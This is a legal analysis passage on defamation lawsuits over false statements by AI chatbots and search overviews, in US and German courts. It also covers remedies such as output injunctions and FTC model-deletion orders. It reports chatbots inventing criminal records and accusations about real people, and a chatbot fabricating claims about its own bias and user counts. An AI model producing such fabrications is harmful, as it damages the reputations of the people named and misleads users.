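### Starbuck v Meta and Starbuck v Google

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He dropped the case (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026) after Meta settled by hiring him to advise on political bias in its chatbot (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*), so no court ruled on the claim.

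His suit against Google, filed in October 2025, relies much more on notice. Starbuck alleges that he first alerted Google publicly in December 2023, when its Bard chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist. An employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He then sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The suit concerns 22 outputs, including false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. They date from two days to more than nine weeks after the second letter.

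On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case, but she did not find that Google had defamed Starbuck. At this stage a Delaware judge has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true and decide only whether he could possibly win. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they identified. She reasoned that they might have listed the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for the outputs, and that those people might have been able to act but did not. Starbuck will have to prove this.

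Google does not argue that the outputs are true, and for this motion it accepted that an AI system's output can be defamatory. It relied on its warnings to users, as OpenAI had in Georgia. Adams declined to consider the warnings yet because she had no evidence of which ones Google had shown to whom.

Some of Starbuck's evidence came from the chatbot itself, which generated claims that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams allowed both allegations to stand for now. In a 2025 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh called statements like these red herrings, because an AI's output about the facts is not an admission by the company that runs it. He is surely right, since a model that invents criminal records can also invent user statistics. But Volokh thought that continuing to publish the false claims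 about Starbuck after Google's staff and lawyers knew about them might be enough to show actual malice.

### Keene v Google and Wolf River v Google

James Keene's story became the television series *Black Bird*, about a prisoner who helps the FBI get information from a suspected serial killer. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. If so, the error seems to be about his role in the events, as in Brian Hood's case.

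In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed part of Keene's defamation suit against Google to proceed. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from the legal news blog Bot Mutiny, reports that he treated Keene as a limited public figure, who has to prove actual malice. Google pointed to a notice that its AI may make mistakes, but the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared.

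Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. He alleges that he complained to Google at least three times in 2025, that Google privately apologised for an unknown error, and that an AI Overview again described him as serving life without parole on 15 June 2026. He also objects to later outputs that called him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin". Google had not answered the new complaint by mid-October, and no court has found that these events took place.

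The life sentence claim would be a clear case of repetition after notice. The "kingpin" output is a different claim, and blocking every mention of a life sentence would not have stopped it. Keene would have to argue that his complaints warned Google about its summaries of his life in general, which is close to the argument that failed for Walters.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, and four of its officers sued Google in March 2025. They allege that AI Overviews falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, they also allege that none of the pages Google cited mentioned such a lawsuit. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked for it to be sent back to state court. That request was still undecided when Haynes Boone wrote about the case. If the court treats Wolf River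 as a private figure, the company may only have to prove negligence, which would make its case easier to win than Starbuck's or Keene's.

As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by PPC Land.

### What a German claimant must show

German law offers a quicker remedy, which is an order to stop making the statement. The claimant must be recognisable in the statement, and the statement must violate her right of personality, which protects her reputation among other things. Companies have a similar right. People normally have to tolerate true statements of fact about themselves, but not false ones. For opinions, the court weighs the claimant's reputation against the speaker's freedom of expression.

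Lind doesn't have to show that the company was at fault. If the statement is damaging enough, the company also has to prove that it is true, which here would mean producing evidence of a conviction that does not exist.

Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that notice matters in Germany because courts there distinguish direct from indirect liability. A search engine that lists other people's pages is only indirectly liable, so it has to act only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Someone who makes a statement is directly liable for it. The main dispute in the German cases is therefore whether an AI answer is the company's own statement.

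### Campact v xAI

On 6 August 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on X that the German campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denies receiving any state money. The regional court in Hamburg issued an injunction on 23 September.

In LG Hamburg (2025), the court held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on Grok's account, even though software had written the post. The court reasoned that users would, if anything, give the post more weight because Grok described its answers as based on facts. xAI had the burden of proving the claim but submitted nothing on whether it was true, so the court did not test how a company might defend such an answer.

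### Two publishers v Google

The Munich case concerns a publishing house and its subsidiary. In January 2026 someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, which Google's search box had suggested. The AI Overview answered yes and described subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never took place. It had mixed up the publishers with other firms. The first page it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

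The publishers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address, so they used its online form. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar text. Two weeks later Google asked them for more information.

The Munich regional court ruled largely for the publishers on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). It held that the overview was Google's own statement because Google's system had composed an answer in its own words and, above all, had made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court added that the publishers therefore could not have sued the owners of those pages.

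A court could apply part of this reasoning to the web-page version of Lind's case, where the accusation does appear on the page. Google argued that some of its claims came from customer reviews. The court replied that Google had adopted these claims by rewording them, and that a few anonymous reviews did not prove them true.

The publishers had complained to Google, so the court did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview began only when it received a complaint. The court rejected the idea that Google had to act only on obvious violations, since Google could compare the overview with the overview's sources. It also gave little weight to the argument that users know they should check AI answers, because an overview that users had to verify every time would be of little use to them.

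The publishers lost on two points. The claim about working with a debt collector was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Another statement they objected to did not appear in either overview.

The court noted that EU data protection law generally takes precedence over national law but protects only people, not companies. A German court might therefore examine Lind's claim, unlike theirs, under the right to erasure before turning to defamation.

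### The appeal and other German rulings

Google says it will appeal and describes the case as one of specific and narrow errors, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. There appears to be no appeal ruling yet. In early June 2026, a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in a different context, treating AI Overviews as a form of search result for which Google is only indirectly liable.

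The Berlin ruling suggests it is too early to say, as Vetrugno does, that German courts are converging on direct liability. One of his examples, a Frankfurt ruling from September 2025, accepted liability only in principle. PPC Land reports that the court dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Another example, a Hamm ruling on unfair competition, may bring the question before Germany's highest civil court.

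### Obeying an order when the answers vary

Google also argued in Munich that no order was necessary because its system had since revised the text, and newer overviews warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The court accepted that the old texts were no longer appearing. But the answers varied, and Google could not reliably rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. In Germany, defendants usually avoid an injunction by signing a binding promise to pay a penalty if they repeat the violation, and Google had not signed one. The court set fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of its order.

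An engineer would agree with the court about the risk. In the earlier testing example, the treated chatbot still accused Lind about 50 times in 10,000 answers. If a court imposed the maximum fine for each accusation, the total would be €12.5 million. It could impose far less, or treat the 50 as a single violation, but a company still can't responsibly promise, based on tests alone, that the chatbot will never repeat the accusation.

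Two features of German law make such an order easier to obey than it sounds. First, each order covers claims as they appeared in particular texts, one Grok post for the Hamburg order and two overviews for the Munich order. German courts usually extend such orders to statements that are the same in substance, so changing a few words doesn't avoid them, but a new accusation would normally need a new case. Second, courts impose these fines only for violations that are the company's fault. A company would have a reasonable defence if it had installed a filter, tested it with many wordings and responded quickly to failures, but not if it had waited for the next model.

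Google's safest course is to show no AI Overview when someone searches for the publisher. Users would still get the links, which is why the court considered the overviews dispensable. A chatbot company has no equally harmless option and would do better to combine a narrow filter with a verified note about Lind.

After the Hamburg order, the technology site heise tested Grok for its article *LG Hamburg*. Grok generated the correct answer, that taxes do not fund Campact, and a statement that it adjusts its answers to comply with the law. Neither output is much evidence of compliance.

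American courts are much more reluctant to forbid speech, especially before a trial. Many will order a defendant not to repeat a particular statement once a court has found it false. By then the case may have lasted years, whereas the publishers in Munich got their order about four months after the first search.

### Orders about outputs and orders about weights

The Hamburg and Munich orders concern only what users see. They let the company choose how to comply, and they work even when no one could trace a fabrication to a document. The claimant can show a violation with a screenshot, whereas a court that ordered a company to remove something from the model's weights would need evidence about the removal procedure.

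Defamation law also gives a court little reason to go further, because an accusation in the weights that never reaches a reader has not harmed anyone's reputation. Someone who objects to a company holding her medical history has to rely on data protection law instead.

Copyright orders can restrict training itself. On 31 July 2026, another chamber of the Munich court prohibited a company from copying certain songs without permission to train a music generator (LG München I, 2026, case 42 O 763/25). The company can obey that order by leaving the songs out. An order not to train on the 30 documents about Lind would be just as clear, but the retraining experiments suggest that the model might still produce the accusation.

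An order about outputs also covers only the outputs the company controls. If a newspaper runs its own copy of an open-weight model, as in the earlier example, then under the Munich reasoning the newspaper would probably be liable, because it offers the chatbot to the public. Lind could sue the newspaper, but she might have to sue each operator separately. The same problem limits what Starbuck could gain from an order about Gemma.

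### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to destroy entire models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face data it had collected without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos.

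The FTC has used the remedy in several later cases. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data that a diet app collected from children without parental permission. In 2023 the doorbell camera company Ring agreed to delete products derived from videos that its staff viewed unlawfully. Later that year the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete its face recognition models, after the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

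Rite Aid's case is the closest to Lind's because its software also linked innocent people to crime, but the FTC acted because of a pattern of errors across many shops and customers. In the other cases, the companies had gained an advantage from data they should not have had, and deletion removed that advantage. The blogger's accusation gives a chatbot company no such advantage, and in the version of Lind's case with no document, no data was improperly obtained.

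The remedy is also out of proportion to a single complaint. The companies in these cases lost specialised models built largely on their own customers' data. Deleting a general chatbot's model to remove one sentence would destroy a system that millions of people use and that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A replacement model could still fabricate the accusation, and any published copies of the old one would still exist.

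Lind could not demand deletion under this law herself, because only the FTC can enforce it. She could report the company and hope her complaint became part of a larger investigation. Press reports in July 2023 said the FTC was investigating OpenAI and had asked about false statements concerning real people. No deletion order appears to have followed.
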